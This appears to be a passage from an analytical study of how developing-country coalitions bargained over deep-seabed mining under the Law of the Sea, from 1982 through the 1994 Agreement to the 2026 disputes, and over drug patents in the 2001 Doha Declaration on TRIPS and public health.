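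The same expectation gave the industrial states a reason to look for another route. In 1980 the United States and West Germany passed laws to license their own companies, and Britain and France followed in 1981. Each government promised to respect the sites the others had licensed, which would protect a company at least from rivals in those countries. The governments described these laws as interim, and the American one allowed no commercial mining before 1988. The G77 called them illegal. Nandan and colleagues think the laws made the group less willing to accommodate the United States in the last stage of the talks.

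Kissinger also had a diplomatic reason to make concessions, because he saw the negotiations as part of wider relations with developing countries, which were pressing for changes to the whole world economy after the 1973 oil shock. It is hard to say how much he conceded for navigation, for the mining companies or for goodwill. He made his main offers in two public speeches, which suggests that goodwill was part of his motive.

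### Divisions inside the group

The G77's members wanted different things from the seabed. Exporters of copper and cobalt wanted little or no mining for many years. Importers of these metals would have gained from cheaper supplies, and countries hoping for a share of the revenue needed the mines to open. Canada and Australia, the only industrial states that were net exporters of the same minerals, had more in common with Zambia on this point than with the United States.

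Geography also divided the group. In another part of the package, coastal members were gaining exclusive rights over resources within 200 nautical miles of their shores, which shrank the common area. Landlocked members could claim no such zone. Zambia, a landlocked copper exporter, argued in 1971 that states like itself would lack the skills and capital to mine, so the international body should be strong enough to mine for them.

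India had different interests because it was exploring the Indian Ocean seabed itself. A resolution attached to the Convention gave early investors priority in getting mining sites, and it listed India among them, alongside France, Japan and the Soviet Union.

The group managed these differences largely by writing them into the treaty. The nickel formula protected exporters and gave importers some new supply. Two of the Council's exporter seats were for developing countries that relied heavily on selling these minerals, and six other seats were for developing countries with special interests, including landlocked states and major importers. The group also negotiated through spokesmen. In 1979 the conference gave the hardest questions to a working group of 21 states, ten of them chosen by the G77, so the group's divided members could still present a single position.

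### The vote of 30 April 1982

The Reagan administration took office in 1981, halted American participation and reviewed the whole text. Its objections included mandatory technology transfer, production limits, the financing of the Enterprise and amendments that could bind the United States without its consent. It returned in March 1982 with a 68-page list of changes that delegates called the Green Book. The G77 considered it for two days and refused to negotiate on that basis. Eleven mostly smaller Western countries, led by Canada, drafted a milder set of amendments, but the head of the American delegation, James Malone, would not discuss them.

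The United Nations' *181st Plenary meeting* (1982) records the end of the negotiations. On the last morning Alvaro de Soto of Peru, speaking for the G77, said that the group would accept the final changes to the text, some of which went further than it liked, provided that the conference adopted the Convention by consensus. Koh then read out a letter from the American delegation asking for a recorded vote. Malone told the meeting that the Canadian group's proposals deserved careful consideration. Koh replied that he wished the Americans had shown more interest a few weeks earlier, when he had tried and failed to start talks on the proposals.

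Later that day the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Report on the Participation by the IOC Representative in the Eleventh Session* (1982) lists the United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela as voting against. Only the American objection was chiefly about mining. Israel opposed the standing that the Convention gave to the Palestine Liberation Organization, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea*. Venezuela, one of the thirteen states that had first proposed the Enterprise, objected to the rules on maritime boundaries.

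Nine of the abstentions came from the Soviet Union and its allies, which thought the resolution on early investors favoured Western companies. Most of them signed the Convention that December. The other abstentions came from Thailand, a G77 member, and from Belgium, Britain, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain and West Germany. The United States never joined, and in 1994 governments rewrote much of what the G77 had won. The difficulty was already visible in the vote, when only two of the eight countries whose companies made up the four consortia, Canada and Japan, voted in favour.

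## Why were the seabed terms rewritten in 1994, and what is left of them?

Most of the governments whose companies hoped to mine the seabed stayed out of the 1982 Convention, and within about two years they had created a way to license mining outside it.

### The reciprocal claims system

The US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 barred Americans from mining the seabed without a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), but claimed no territory there. It also provided for mutual recognition of licences with countries that had similar laws.

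Mutual recognition works only if the licences do not overlap, and several companies had explored the same stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In September 1982 the United States, Britain, France and West Germany agreed on a procedure for finding and settling the overlaps. In August 1984 Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands joined them in a Provisional Understanding, in which each government agreed not to license any area of seabed that another had already allocated. NOAA issued exploration licences to the four consortia that year.

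These licences protected a company from rivals in eight countries, but not from Soviet, Chinese or Indian ones. In 1985 the Preparatory Commission, in which signatories of the Convention were setting up the International Seabed Authority, declared such claims "wholly illegal". France and Japan took part in the Understanding, but they had also signed the Convention, and in 1987 they registered sites with the Commission as a hedge. We cannot know whether banks would have lent against a reciprocal licence, because no company tried to mine under one. Even so, the system let governments wait for better terms without giving up their companies' sites.

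President Reagan had set out his terms in January 1982, including assured access for qualified companies and voting that reflected each state's economic interests and financial contributions. According to the United Nations record of a meeting that spring, a sponsor of amendments to the mining chapter called production policy central and said disagreement over it sometimes held up other questions. The conference adopted the text with the production ceiling still in it, and in July Reagan announced the United States would not sign.

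In March 1983 he also broke up the package deal by declaring that the United States would treat the Convention's rules on navigation and coastal waters as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It would respect other countries' coastal rights if they respected American passage. The G77's leverage had depended on the maritime powers' belief that only a treaty could secure passage through the straits. When Iran signed in December 1982, it had stated that only parties to the Convention could claim the new right of passage. But American ships kept using the straits, so the navy did not need the United States to sign.

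### The mines that never opened

Meanwhile metal prices stayed low, and a seabed mining industry did not develop. By 1990 private investment in it had virtually ceased, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues Relating to the Deep Seabed Mining* (2002). A group of experts advising the Preparatory Commission concluded that commercial mining was unlikely before 2010.

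The delay made it easier for industrial states to stay out, since their companies were losing nothing by it. It also changed the G77's incentives, because the Convention would enter into force a year after the sixtieth ratification, and its members would then have to pay for an Authority with no mines to supervise. Once mining approached, they would also have to finance the Enterprise. The United States, which paid a quarter of the UN's regular budget, would have been the largest contributor had it joined. Kenya's delegate pointed out in 1994 that less than a third of all states had ratified, and that only one of those was a developed industrial country.

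The Cold War had also ended, and many developing countries were opening their economies to private investors, often under pressure from creditors. A state-backed international mining company had less support than in 1976, even within the G77. Japan's delegate told the General Assembly that reliance on markets had replaced the conditions that shaped the 1982 regime.

Industrial states still had reasons to want a settlement. They liked most of the Convention, and its rules on fishing zones, pollution and passage might be weaker if they stayed out. The British government had told Parliament in 1984 that it hoped for further negotiations. In 1987 the G77 offered to talk to any interested country, including those that had not signed.

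### Four years of informal talks

In July 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, invited about thirty states to discuss Part XI, the Convention's chapter on seabed mining. The United States was sceptical at first. The participants drew up a list of nine problems:

- the costs to member states
- the Enterprise
- decision-making
- the review conference
- technology transfer
- production limits
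- the compensation fund for land-based producers
- the financial terms of contracts
- the environment

Many of the items matched objections that the Reagan administration had raised in 1981. The negotiators were now working from a list of the industrial states' complaints, whereas in the 1970s they had worked from texts that G77 chairmen drafted in light of Assembly resolutions.

From 1992 the talks were open to every interested state, and as many as 90 delegations took part. There were fifteen rounds in all, the last ending in June 1994. The UN kept no official records and issued its notes on the discussions only in English. The lack of official records made it easy for delegates to try out ideas without committing their governments, but small delegations that missed a round must have found it harder to follow what had happened.

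By late 1992 the outlines of a solution were visible, and negotiators turned to its legal form. A UN note of April 1993 listed four options. Two were a protocol amending the Convention and an agreement on how to interpret it. Under the third, states would set up an initial Authority and Enterprise for an interim period, and a later conference would settle the permanent rules when mining became feasible. Under the fourth, the Authority itself would work out the unsolved problems. The third option would have let the G77 postpone the hardest concessions until the minerals were worth something again, but it was risky because nobody knew which side would be stronger by then.

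In August 1993, officials from eleven countries circulated an unsigned draft, known as the Boat Paper after the drawing on its cover. Six were from developing countries (Brazil, Fiji, Indonesia, Jamaica, Kenya and Nigeria), and the others were from Australia, Britain, Germany, Italy and the United States. Sierra Leone proposed its own paper, but the Boat Paper quickly became the basis for negotiations. The investors who had registered sites with the Preparatory Commission jointly proposed amendments to it. This group included India as well as France, Japan, China and Russia.

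Guyana's ratification in November 1993 was the sixtieth, so the Convention would enter into force in November 1994 whether or not the talks succeeded. The United States voted for the new agreement, which the General Assembly adopted on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

### What the 1994 Agreement changed

States avoided a formal amendment. They called the new treaty an agreement on the "implementation" of Part XI, but gave it priority wherever the two texts conflicted. The Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) reproduces the clauses on how states would join and when the Agreement would take effect. Any state that ratified the Convention after that automatically accepted the Agreement. A state that had already ratified could sign under a simplified procedure, and its consent would take effect after a year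 unless it objected. The Agreement needed forty parties to enter into force, including at least five developed countries that had invested in seabed mining.

The changes were largest where the G77 had won most in 1982.

| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer | Contractors must offer to sell their mining technology to the Enterprise, and to developing countries working reserved sites, if they cannot buy it elsewhere | No duty to sell. The Enterprise and developing countries buy on the open market or form joint ventures, and the Authority may ask contractors to help |
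| Funding of the Enterprise | Members finance its first mine through loans and guarantees | No duty to finance a mine. The Enterprise must begin with joint ventures, and the Authority's secretariat does its work until then |
| Production limits | A ceiling tied to growth in nickel demand, with 38,000 tonnes reserved for the Enterprise | No ceiling. Trade rules limit subsidies for seabed mining |
| Council voting | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus where possible, otherwise two-thirds, provided that no chamber of the Council has a majority against |
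| Review of the system | Three-quarters of members could eventually adopt amendments that bound everyone | Those provisions no longer apply |

The chambers are groups of Council members with a shared interest. The four large consumers form one, the four big investors another and the four exporters a third. Since 1994, any three of the four consumers have been able to block a decision that goes to a vote. Under the 1982 rules, blocking one took at least ten members. Developing countries elected to the other 24 seats also form a chamber, so the G77 gained a veto too, though many more members must agree to use it. Adopting mining rules still requires consensus.

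Much of the original system survived. The deep seabed is still the common heritage of mankind. The Authority still decides who may explore and mine, and each company from an industrial country must still give up a site, or its equivalent, for the Enterprise or developing countries. Contractors must still pay the Authority, which must share the proceeds fairly, with special regard to developing countries. Exporters of land-based minerals lost the production ceiling but gained limits on subsidies, which Chile's delegate insisted that members uphold. The compensation fund became an economic assistance fund that depends on the Authority having money left over.

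### Capitulation or rescue?

The Indian lawyer R. P. Anand called his 1997 article on the changes *Common Heritage of Mankind: Mutilation of an Ideal*. Some delegates who voted for the Agreement had similar objections. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Official Records, Forty-eighth Session, 101st Meeting* (1994), Iran's representative complained that the Enterprise would get no preferential treatment, and could hardly imagine it competing with other miners after losing its guaranteed funds and nickel quota. Cuba, a nickel exporter, regretted losing the protection of the production limits but voted in favour, saying that this was "not the time to weigh the advantages and disadvantages".

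Other developing countries said the Agreement would save the Convention. Kenya's delegate said in the previous day's debate that reopening the package "was not easy for States such as mine", which had already ratified it, but he thought that the impasse since 1982 had threatened the balance of the whole Convention, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Official Records, Forty-eighth Session, 100th Meeting* (1994) records. Jamaica's delegate argued that a convention designed for all mankind had to secure the participation of all mankind. The G77's chairman, Hasjim Djalal of Indonesia, announced that the group accepted and endorsed the Agreement. The seven states that abstained included Peru, which had announced the G77's acceptance of the Convention's final text in 1982, and Russia, which complained mainly about costs.

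Lawyers on the delegations also disagreed about how the Agreement affected the 1982 text. Brazil's delegate said it was not a formal amendment, and that reading it as one would endanger the integrity of the Convention. David Anderson, for Britain, replied that the new provisions "supersede in effect" the old ones. Poland's delegate, who was not fully satisfied with the result, thought it would modify the Convention "very seriously in some cases". Anderson and Poland's delegate were plainly right on the substance. Brazil's reading still mattered because it allowed governments that had ratified the Convention to accept the changes without admitting that the treaty had been reopened.

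The 1994 terms are closer to Nixon's 1970 offer of licences and royalties than to the 1982 Convention, though they add the reserved sites and the developing countries' veto in the Council. By this rough measure, the G77 got a modest improvement on the first American offer after twenty-four years of negotiation. The result looks much better compared with the reciprocal claims system, in which developing countries had no votes or sites.

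The G77 also conceded little of immediate value. Its members gave up a share of production quotas at a time when no seabed mines existed, and gained members who could fund the Authority. The Convention had 106 parties by November 1996, according to the United Nations (1996), up from just over sixty at the time of the vote. Four industrial states that had stayed out, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain, had joined by 1997. The G77 had made its concessions largely to bring in the United States, which had asked for most of them. The United States signed the Agreement and took part in the Authority provisionally until 1998, but it is still not a party to the Convention because the Senate has never approved it.

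### Nauru's notice and the mining code

The Authority began issuing exploration contracts in 2001. By July 2026 it had issued 31, according to a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group (*Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*, 2026). To move from exploration to commercial mining, a contractor needs a set of rules known as the mining code.

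The 1994 Agreement includes a clause meant to prevent members from delaying the code forever. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline, it must still consider the application and may provisionally approve it. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, used the clause in June 2021. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company.

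NORI explores sites in the areas reserved under the parallel system, so this part of the G77's bargain has worked to some extent. A developing country used its privileged access to a reserved site, but by sponsoring a foreign company's subsidiary, with foreign capital and technology. The drafters intended these sites mainly for the Enterprise, which has never mined anything.

The two years ran out in July 2023 without a mining code. Members disagree about royalties, inspections and, above all, environmental damage, the only item on the 1990 list without its own section in the 1994 Agreement. More than 40 governments now support a moratorium, including Britain, Mexico and Brazil. Industrial states had wanted the consensus rule to stop the G77 from imposing rules that made mining unprofitable, but governments that oppose mining can now use it to block any rules at all.

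### The American route reopens

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, which directed federal agencies to speed up seabed mining under American law, including in areas outside any country's jurisdiction. Within days The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to NOAA under the 1980 Act. The company had used a developing country's privileges to enter the Authority's system, and was now trying to bypass that system through the older American law.

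NOAA certified the subsidiary's exploration application in September 2026, a step before granting a licence. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a press release from one of the plaintiffs, also reports that several other applications are pending. One applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., announced in June that NOAA had found its application in "substantial compliance" (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*).

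A separate American programme covers US waters, where the Authority has no role. The government awarded its first leases there in November 2026, after a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). A federal court has since ruled that regulators broke the Endangered Species Act by failing to assess the risks to marine life (Common Dreams, 2026, *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US*). The ruling does not change the status of the international seabed.

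An American licence for the international seabed is worth less in one respect than it was in 1984, because the other seven members of the Provisional Understanding have all since joined the Convention, which forbids them to recognise mining rights acquired outside it. A company with only an American licence would need ships, smelters and customers, and many of these are in member states. The Metals Company, for example, has worked with Allseas, an offshore contractor based in Switzerland, and with a smelter in Japan. Investors still see value in the American route. The company's shares rose 13% on 9 November, when it said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

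### The response from the Authority and its members

In 1994 the G77 insisted that mining could take place only under the Convention and the Agreement. After the executive order, the Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho of Brazil, took the same position, saying that the rule binds even states outside the Convention. The Authority cannot enforce the rule against the United States, but it has some leverage over companies that also want its contracts.

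The Council asked its Legal and Technical Commission to investigate whether contractors had broken their obligations. NORI and its sister company Tonga Offshore Mining then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the international tribunal that the Convention created. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the chamber's first contentious cases. On 18 July 2026 the chamber issued orders on interim measures, leaving the main dispute for later. The company's decision to sue suggests that it values its contracts with the Authority even while it seeks American ones, much as France and Japan took part in both systems in the 1980s.

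At its meeting that month, the Council again postponed the mining code and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The contract was probably NORI's, which was due to end that month after fifteen years. If so, the Council chose to keep the company under contract while investigating it.

Developing countries no longer bargain over the seabed as a single group. Since 2018, the Africa Group has pressed for higher payments from miners, help for countries whose own mines would lose business, and a working Enterprise, which are much the same aims developing countries had in the 1970s. Brazil and Mexico want a moratorium. Nauru and Tonga want the companies they sponsor to mine. They all have an interest in defending the Authority against American licences, but they disagree about whether it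 should ever issue mining contracts.

As of early December 2026, nobody is mining the international seabed commercially, so the Authority has no royalties to share. It is hard to credit the Convention with the lack of mining, because low prices and technical difficulty kept miners away for most of the period. NOAA's pending decision on a commercial recovery permit for The Metals Company would be a better test of the Convention's influence. The permit would be the first under the 1980 Act.

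## How did the Africa Group win the 2001 declaration on patents and medicines?

The G77 had bargained over mines that had not yet opened, whereas by 2001 factories in India and Brazil were already making cheap copies of the main HIV drugs. But African governments were not sure that trade law allowed them to buy the copies.

That law was the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which came with WTO membership from 1995. Before the talks that produced it, about 50 countries, including Brazil, India, Egypt, Spain and Portugal, granted no patents on medicines, according to *TRIPS, Patents and Access to Medicines* (Oh, 2001), a briefing paper from the campaign group Third World Network. Some patented only the process for making a drug, so a firm that found another process could legally sell the same drug. TRIPS ended this by requiring patents of at least twenty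 years on both products and processes. Industrial countries had to comply from 1996 and most developing countries from 2000, though those that had never patented drugs could wait until 2005. The least-developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, had until 2006.

### What TRIPS allowed

TRIPS also contained flexibilities, provisions that let governments limit patent rights. The best known is the compulsory licence, a government's permission to make or import a patented product without the patent holder's consent. Under Article 31, the applicant must normally have tried to negotiate with the patent holder first, although a government can waive this requirement in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The patent holder must receive adequate payment, and most of the output must go to the domestic market. Article 31 does not limit a government's reasons for granting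 a licence.

Governments could also allow parallel imports, which are patented products bought in a country where the patent holder sells them for less. In a 1998 survey that Oh cites, 100 tablets of Glaxo's ulcer drug Zantac cost $2 in India, $23 in Australia, $97 in Tanzania and $150 in South Africa. A wholesaler may buy in India and sell in South Africa only if the patent holder's control over a packet ends with its first sale anywhere in the world. Lawyers call the end of that control the exhaustion of rights, and Article 6 of TRIPS kept the issue out of WTO disputes.

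Governments could not be sure how WTO judges would read these provisions, and a country that guessed wrong could lose a case and face trade retaliation. James Love, an American campaigner, discussed the provisions in 1994 with Adrian Otten, the senior trade official for intellectual property. Love recalls in Knowledge Ecology International's *What the 2001 Doha Declaration Changed* that Otten thought the conditions would make compulsory licences quite difficult to grant.

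### South Africa and Brazil

In February 1998 South Africa's pharmaceutical association and about forty drug companies, mostly multinationals, sued the South African government over a 1997 law. The law allowed parallel imports, made pharmacies' prices more transparent and encouraged generic versions of drugs whose patents had expired. The companies argued that it violated both TRIPS and the constitution. *TRIPS, Pharmaceutical Patents and Access to Essential Medicines* (’t Hoen, 2003) recounts how the United States withheld trade benefits and threatened sanctions to get the law repealed, and how the European Commission joined in. ’t Hoen was herself a participant, as she ran the medicines campaign at Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity.

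American AIDS activists took up the case in 1999, confronting Vice-President Al Gore at his presidential campaign rallies and accusing him of killing babies in Africa. At the end of that year President Clinton announced a change of policy, and in May 2000 he issued an order supporting compulsory licences for HIV drugs in sub-Saharan Africa. The companies went to court without their governments' support. During the trial it emerged that the section they most objected to followed a draft by experts at the World Intellectual Property Organization, which made it hard to call the section a breach of international law. The companies dropped the suit unconditionally in April 2001.

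Brazil faced a case at the WTO itself. Since the mid-1990s it had offered free HIV treatment to everyone who needed it, and AIDS deaths fell by more than half between 1996 and 1999. Brazil made some of the drugs in its own factories and threatened compulsory licences to bargain down the price of others. In early 2001 the United States challenged Article 68 of Brazil's patent law, which allowed compulsory licences on patents whose holders did not manufacture in Brazil within three years. The United States argued that this discriminated against imports, which TRIPS forbids. Campaigners feared the challenge would endanger the treatment programme, and on 25 June the United States withdrew the case.

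No court ruled on either dispute. Both governments kept their laws, but other health ministers had seen how hard such laws were to defend and had no ruling to rely on.

### The price of treatment

In early 2001 a year's treatment with the standard combination of three HIV drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 in rich countries. Cipla, an Indian company, then offered it to MSF for $350 and to other buyers for up to $600. Oh gives similar figures for the separate drugs. Lamivudine, stavudine and nevirapine together cost $10,368 a year at American prices, $600 from Cipla and $347 from Hetero, another Indian firm.

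Some of that gap reflects American prices, which African health ministries might not have paid. But brand-name drugs could be expensive in Africa too. Fluconazole, which treats a form of meningitis common in AIDS patients, sold for $10.50 in Kenya under its brand name and for $0.29 as a generic in Thailand.

About 25 million of the 36 million people with HIV lived in sub-Saharan Africa. When treatment cost $10,000 a year per patient, an official could say that treating them was impossible whatever patent law allowed. After the price fell to $350, treatment was still expensive for a poor country, but a patent could plausibly be the reason a patient went without it.

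### The Africa Group's request

On 5 April 2001, while the South African suit was still before the court, *Africa Presses WTO on Drug Patents* (Capdevila, 2001) reported that the African members wanted a special session of the TRIPS Council, the WTO body that oversees the agreement. Tadeous Chifamba of Zimbabwe, speaking for the group, said recent legal challenges had shown how unclear the rules were. He wanted the session to feed into the ministerial conference due in Doha that November. The Council agreed to hold the session.

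As in the seabed talks, the coalition had a sympathetic chairman: the Council was chaired by Boniface Chidyausiku, also of Zimbabwe. According to Knowledge Ecology International, Martin Khor of Third World Network had approached him earlier in the year about putting medicines on the Doha agenda.

The Africa Group and seventeen other states, including Brazil, India, Thailand and Barbados, submitted a joint paper for the session on 20 June. The WTO's *TRIPS and Public Health* (2001) reproduces it. The number of sponsors in press reports ranged from 46 to 50, mostly because reporters disagreed about the size of the Africa Group.

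The paper argued that TRIPS already allowed what its sponsors wanted to do. It did not ask ministers to rewrite the agreement, though the sponsors reserved the right to propose changes later. Article 31 set procedures for compulsory licences but did not list permitted reasons, and some rich countries had used such licences extensively. The sponsors also argued that members should read every provision in the light of Articles 7 and 8, which refer to social welfare and public health. They refused to let the Council discuss differential pricing, under which companies would offer poor countries discounts, because they thought it belonged at the World Health Organization and should never limit governments' rights. Unlike a compulsory licence, a discount requires the company's agreement, and the company can withdraw it.

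About 40 delegations spoke. *Patents vs Public Health issue won't go away* (Raghavan, 2001) notes that most sent their ambassadors, who usually left this Council to technical staff. According to *Developing countries call for action on TRIPS at Doha WTO Ministerial Conference* (Oh, 2001), the European Union agreed that members could use compulsory licences for any reason if they followed the procedures. Norway suggested that rich countries hold back from bringing disputes until the law was clearer. The United States maintained that TRIPS already struck the right balance. It said that Article 6 did not authorise parallel imports and that failure to manufacture locally could never justify a compulsory licence. It also advised members to avoid documents from organisations "that lack the WTO's expertise".

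In July the American delegation tried to confine the talks to HIV/AIDS and opposed any statement by ministers that TRIPS did not prevent health measures, as Oh (2001) reported from Geneva. Rich states had already tried to narrow the subject at the WTO's Seattle conference in 1999, where a working paper proposed compulsory licences for drugs on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines. ’t Hoen points out that only about 11 of the 306 products on the list were patented anywhere, partly because high prices usually kept drugs off the list.

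### The rival drafts of September

The coalition circulated a draft declaration on 19 September, by which time Bangladesh and Haiti had joined the sponsors. Raghavan (2001), in *Developing country proposals for Ministerial Declaration on TRIPS*, prints the draft's fourteen operative paragraphs. The first was a single sentence, under which no part of TRIPS "shall prevent" a government from acting to protect its people's health.

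The United States and Switzerland answered with a paper backed by Australia, Canada and Japan. It began as a preamble on access to medicines for HIV/AIDS and other pandemics. Six paragraphs of clarifications followed two days later, with the Czech Republic and New Zealand as new sponsors and Australia no longer listed. The United States had softened its position since June, as the paper accepted that TRIPS did not prevent members from choosing their own rules on exhaustion. In an account of both meetings distributed by Africa Action (2001), an American campaign group, Oh described the concession as grudging because the paper still seemed to limit parallel imports to goods sold with the patent holder's consent.

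The European Union offered a third text. The EU wanted members to implement TRIPS in a way that ensured affordable medicines for all, but its wording on licences and parallel imports was almost identical to the American paper's. Observers in Geneva expected the EU to mediate. If it settled with the developing countries, the United States and Switzerland would be nearly alone.

### Anthrax and the draft of October

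In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September, letters containing anthrax killed a handful of people in the United States. The standard treatment was ciprofloxacin, sold as Cipro, on which the German company Bayer held the patent. The American and Canadian governments threatened to use compulsory licences to get it more cheaply. Both governments were resisting the coalition's draft, which was meant to protect the use of such licences.

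The anthrax scare made the American position embarrassing to defend, but it had a limited effect on the text and left the central disagreement unresolved. On 27 October, at the height of the scare, Stuart Harbinson, the chairman of the WTO's General Council, issued a draft for ministers, the WTO's *Draft Declaration on Intellectual Property* (2001). The draft still had rival endings to its title, "Access to Medicines" and "Public Health", and two versions of the main clause. One was close to the coalition's wording. The other referred to a member's ability to deal with "public health crises such as HIV/AIDS" and added that the declaration "does not add to or diminish" anyone's rights and obligations. The clauses on compulsory licences had no rival versions, but the United States had accepted in June, before the scare, that Article 31 did not list permitted reasons for granting them.

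Harbinson's draft also contained a five-year moratorium on disputes over laws that improved access to patented drugs for HIV/AIDS and other pandemics in sub-Saharan Africa. The Africa Group had asked in June for a moratorium that covered all members. The narrower version would have protected Kenya and South Africa, but not Brazil, India, Thailand or even Egypt, which belonged to the Africa Group. A second clause let the least-developed countries wait until 2016 to protect drug patents, which helped Uganda but not Kenya. An African minister who cared only about lawsuits at home could have accepted both clauses and given up the general principle.

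### Four days in Doha

Ministers met from 9 November. On 11 November, MSF and seven other campaign groups issued a statement from Doha welcoming the position of 71 African, Caribbean and Pacific states (MSF 2001). Despite the offer of a separate truce, these states still insisted that nothing in TRIPS "shall prevent" governments from protecting public health.

Negotiators settled the text on 14 November after an all-night session. Nicky Lewis reported for the science news site SciDev.Net that failure would have threatened the outcome of the whole conference. The final wording was a compromise between Harbinson's two versions and left out the truce.

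| Subject | Coalition's draft | American and Swiss paper | Adopted declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Public health in general | HIV/AIDS and other pandemics | Public health problems, "especially" those from HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis, malaria and other epidemics |
| Main clause | Nothing in TRIPS "shall prevent" health measures | TRIPS helps to make medicines available | TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" health measures |
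| Compulsory licences | Members choose the grounds; no prior negotiation in emergencies | Members choose the grounds | Members choose the grounds and decide what counts as an emergency |
| Parallel imports | Members set their own rules | Members set their own rules, apparently only for goods sold with the patent holder's consent | Members set their own rules "without challenge" |
| Exports to countries without drug factories | Allowed | No proposal reported | Left to the TRIPS Council to solve by the end of 2002 |
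| Trade sanctions over health measures | Members must not impose or threaten them | No proposal reported | No provision |
| Extra time to comply | Five more years for developing and least-developed countries | No proposal reported | Least-developed countries need not protect drug patents until 2016 |

By a rough count, five of the fourteen paragraphs the coalition proposed have a counterpart in the WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001). Ministers postponed two more, both on exports. The declaration omits the other seven, including those on sanctions, restraint in bringing disputes and the use of companies' test data to approve generics.

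### "Does not and should not prevent"

The coalition's "shall" wording would have worked like an exception. Suppose a government licensed a local firm to make an HIV drug and refused to pay the patent holder. Article 31 requires payment, but the government could have argued that payment made treatment unaffordable and that nothing in TRIPS could prevent it from acting.

The adopted wording makes that argument much weaker. "Does not" describes the existing agreement and implies that TRIPS, read correctly, never conflicts with health policy. "Should not" directs interpreters toward readings that avoid such a conflict. Ministers also softened the next sentence, which says members "can and should", rather than "shall", interpret TRIPS in a way that supports public health and "promote", rather than "ensure", access to medicines for all. They also reaffirmed their commitment to TRIPS, so a government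 that refuses to pay patent holders would still breach Article 31.

The declaration carried legal weight even though ministers neither amended TRIPS nor used the WTO's special procedure for binding interpretations, which requires a recommendation from the responsible council and allows adoption by three-quarters of the members. Under the customary rules for reading treaties, judges must take into account any later agreement between the parties about what a treaty means. The declaration's main clause begins with "We agree", and all 142 members adopted it by consensus, so a WTO panel could hardly ignore it where the text of TRIPS was open to more than one reading. It would have much less force against a clear rule such as the duty to pay patent holders.

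### How Odell and Sell explain the result

Odell and Sell find both the agreement and its terms surprising, given the position before the talks. They give most weight to reframing, the coalition's success in getting people in rich countries to see drug patents as a health matter. They also stress that the members stayed together and that campaign groups worked alongside them.

Much of the reframing came before the coalition took up the subject at the WTO. MSF, Health Action International and the Consumer Project on Technology held a meeting on compulsory licences for AIDS drugs in Geneva in March 1999. That November they brought 350 people to Amsterdam, where participants called for a WTO working group on access to medicines. By the time Chifamba asked for his special session, campaigners had made American policy a liability for Gore, and African diplomats turned that pressure into legal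 text.

The campaigners also helped with the text. Oh's briefing paper of June 2001 reviewed a draft that several developing countries' delegations discussed at Indonesia's mission in Geneva. Most of the detailed accounts come from campaigners, who had reason to emphasize their own role. But the coalition's official paper also credits "strong pressure from domestic and international public opinion" for the end of the South African suit, along with the government's resolve and the weakness of the companies' arguments.

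Abbott (2002), a law professor, also argues in *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* that developing countries succeeded by forming a coalition and maintaining it throughout the negotiations. The October draft supports him, since it offered African and least-developed members a separate deal and the coalition's general clauses survived anyway. The other side was less united. Norway and, on some points, the EU sided with the developing countries in June, and Australia withdrew its name from the American paper within two days. It is hard to tell how much of the result was due to the coalition's discipline and how much to its opponents' divisions.

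### Did rich states give way because they needed a trade round?

An alternative explanation is that rich states conceded on medicines to get a new round of trade talks, which they wanted more. The EU and Japan were campaigning for a round that covered investment, competition and public procurement. They were under pressure to cut protection for their farmers and wanted gains elsewhere in return. The United States wanted a round too. The Seattle conference had collapsed in 1999, and a second failure would have damaged the WTO. Because the WTO decided by consensus, the coalition could block the launch.

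Both sides understood this. In June, delegates suspected the EU was being accommodating to keep medicines from overshadowing the round. In September, an African diplomat called the medicines talks "a confidence building exercise" and asked how members could negotiate new agreements if they could not clarify an old one. Ministers launched the round at Doha on the same day they adopted the declaration.

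This probably explains why the rich states could not refuse, but not why the coalition did so well on medicines in particular. In October the Africa Group also submitted a much wider set of proposals for reforming TRIPS, as Third World Network (2001) reported. The same states brought these proposals to the same conference with the same power to block, but ministers did not adopt them as a reform of the agreement. The trade round also had little to do with the companies' retreat in South Africa, and Clinton's order of May 2000 came after the failed attempt to launch a round at Seattle.

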